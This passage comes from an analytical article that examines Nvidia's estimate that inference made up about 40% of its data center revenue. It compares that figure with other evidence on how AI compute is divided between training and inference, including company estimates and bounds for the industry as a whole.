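Computing has no single measure. A common unit is the H100 equivalent, which Voronoi calculates by comparing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100, a Hopper GPU. But a chip generating text often has to wait for data from memory, so its peak rate is a poor guide to how much text it can produce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

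### Chips that change jobs after the sale

On the February 2024 call, C.J. Muse asked Huang how long customers expected their Nvidia equipment to be useful, and whether today's training clusters would become tomorrow's inference clusters. "Yeah, that's the really cool part," Huang replied, according to Rev. He said Nvidia's chips were programmable and had run every major type of neural network since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the deep learning boom. He added that Nvidia could keep improving the software on chips customers already owned.

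Huang's answer explains why a cluster can switch workloads, but he didn't say how many clusters had done so or how long after purchase. By August 2026 Nvidia was regularly promoting this flexibility, and Kress called the platform "fungible for every model and workload."

Some customers may change their mix of training and inference within a day. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. If the same chips serve users during busy hours and train models overnight, Nvidia can't accurately label their sale as only training or only inference.

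Chips also don't start running as soon as they are sold. Epoch AI estimated that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running, assuming a lag of one quarter.

Rapid growth made these problems less serious in early 2024. More than three quarters of Nvidia's data center revenue over fiscal 2023 and 2024 came from the second year. Recent purchases made up most of the installed base, at least among Nvidia's chips, so the inference share of that year's sales could be a fair guide to how the chips were used if customers used them as planned.

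That defense has weakened with time. Fiscal 2024 contributed only about 7% of the roughly $643 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia earned from the start of fiscal 2023 to October 2026. Even if the estimate was exactly right for the chips sold that year, they are a small part of what customers bought over the whole period.

### Other companies' chips

Nvidia's estimate covers only its own products. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. Amazon also has its own chips, called Trainium. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic divides its work among TPUs, Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

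The industry's inference share also depends on how other suppliers' chips are used. If Voronoi's 65.5% is Nvidia's share of the industry's computing, and 40% of the work on Nvidia's chips is inference, that inference makes up 0.655 × 0.40, or 26.2%, of the industry's total. Other suppliers provide the remaining 34.5%. The industry's inference share is then about 26% if their chips do no inference, and about 61% (26.2% plus 34.5%) if they do only inference.

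The gap between the two bounds equals the other suppliers' share of computing. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at over 60%. If it were exactly 60%, the range would be 24% to 64%. Uncertainty about Nvidia's own estimate also widens the range. If Nvidia has the market share that Voronoi reports, and inference accounts for 35% to 45% of the computing on its chips, the industry figure could be between 23% and 64%.

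These bounds are still too narrow because they treat a share of revenue as a share of computing. They also combine an inference estimate for fiscal 2024 with shipments from late 2025. The market share is also an estimate. Epoch AI, for example, derives its sales data from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

Neither extreme is realistic, since Google both trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs. If the other chips also spent 40% of their time on inference, the industry figure would be 40%. In August 2026, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips. Huang replied that many custom chips were only for inference, whereas Nvidia's platform covered the whole life of a model. His remark suggests that the industry figure could be higher than 40%. If the other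 suppliers' chips did 80% inference, for example, it would be about 54%. However, Huang was promoting Nvidia's flexibility, and he gave no numbers.

The range may have widened during 2026. Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of them in the third quarter, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's sales were also growing quickly, so it isn't clear how much its market share changed. If its share had fallen to 55%, the bounds at 40% inference would be 22% and 67%.

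### Work that is both training and inference

The 40% includes recommender systems as well as chatbots. The line between training a recommender and using it is fairly clear, but newer training methods are harder to classify. To make synthetic data, for example, a developer uses an existing model to write text, such as worked solutions to math problems, and then trains another model on it. Writing the solutions is inference, even though the developer does it to train the other model.

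Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the better of its own answers, mixes training and inference more closely. Much of the computing can go into generating the answers.

In February 2024, neither Kress nor Huang explained how Nvidia classified this work. In August 2026, Huang put synthetic data under data preparation, the first of his four phases. Epoch AI counts generating synthetic data as research and development (R&D).

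Such choices can change a compute split considerably. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so inference was about 26% of the total. Suppose that a fifth of the R&D spending, or $1 billion, went to generating synthetic data and the answers used in reinforcement learning. Counting that as inference would raise the share to 41%.

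Companies also use non-inference compute for more than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion, or roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

### Nvidia's interest and the press

Since 2024, Nvidia has had growing reason to want investors to believe that demand for inference will last. The industry analyst Jack Gold, quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia GTC* (2026), said that Nvidia was "trying hard to reposition itself as the inference AI company" as new competitors entered that market. Nvidia has also made financial commitments that are safer if people keep paying to run models. By August 2026, it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and was offering credit support for some of their computing. It also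 guaranteed some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue in return for a share of what they earned above that amount.

Nvidia's motive to exaggerate matters mainly because outsiders can't check the judgments behind its estimate. The motive doesn't show that Nvidia did exaggerate. The company put the estimate in its annual report, and Huang also told investors in February 2024 that training was continuing because models were getting larger.

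Some press coverage also misreported the estimate. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q1 shines, splits stock 10-for-1 amid data center boom*, an article on the results of May 2024, lists inference as "in the mid-40s as percent of data center revenue." Kress had put it at about 40%. The mid-40s figure was the large cloud providers' share, as the *Q1 2025 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call* transcript and Kress's written remarks, quoted in the same article, confirm. The confusion may have arisen because, after giving that figure on the call, she began her next sentence with "Training and inferencing."

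The article also leaves out the period the number covers. Readers would naturally take a number in a list of the quarter's highlights as that quarter's inference share, but Kress's 40% covered four quarters. Anyone who compared the number with the February estimate would have seen a rise of about five points in three months, which Nvidia never reported.

CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported the February number and its period correctly, but wrote that training "gave way to inference workloads" as businesses began to deploy AI. Some businesses may have made that change, but Nvidia's revenue doesn't show it happening overall. If inference brought in 40% of data center revenue in fiscal 2024, everything else brought in $28.5 billion, nearly twice the entire data center revenue of the year before.

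### Estimates from other sources

Other evidence about the compute split comes from single companies, and it measures several different things.

| Company | Period | What is divided | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Fiscal 2024 | Data center revenue | about 40% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Spending on rented computing | about 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Computing | roughly half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Spending on computing | about 40% |
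| Google | 2019 to 2021 | Energy used for machine learning | about 60% |
| Meta | Published in 2022 | Power capacity for AI | about 70% |

Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate for OpenAI on press reports about documents the company shared with investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, and so counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Without that adjustment, the inference share would be 31%.

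The estimate also leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this cost was significant but may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference spending. If the two had been equal, inference would have accounted for about 42% of the combined spending. Inference's share of spending on OpenAI's models could therefore be well below Nvidia's 40% or close to it, depending on whose spending is included.

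Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and devoted a larger share to R&D in 2024. A company's split can therefore change a lot in a year, which is a good reason not to apply Nvidia's 2024 estimate to later years, even for customers that use only Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic's spending split for 2025 is similar to Nvidia's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because it covers one developer in a later year, and that developer used several suppliers' chips. Epoch AI started from reports in The Information that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The margin implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated that as spending on inference, which makes inference about 40% of the $6.8 billion spent on training and inference together.

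More recent figures for Anthropic cover its total costs. Citing the company's prospectus, Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) urged the US markets regulator to ask for more information, including how much Anthropic pays each of its cloud providers.

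Older disclosures from Google and Meta point to higher inference shares. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), David Patterson and colleagues reported that inference took about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. In *Sustainable AI* (2022), Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues at Meta put the split of the company's AI power capacity at roughly 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Both companies were already running models for billions of users. Their figures predate the chatbot boom and the large training runs that came with it, so they can't simply replace Nvidia's estimate.

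In March 2026 Gold made a still higher forecast, that inference would make up 80% to 85% of AI workloads within one or two years. That figure can't be compared directly with a share of revenue or computing, because a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months could count as one workload, and so could a small company's chatbot.

Better information from the AI labs would still not cover most of the industry's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google and Meta used much of the rest, for their own AI labs, for products such as search and advertising, and in Google's case for cloud customers.
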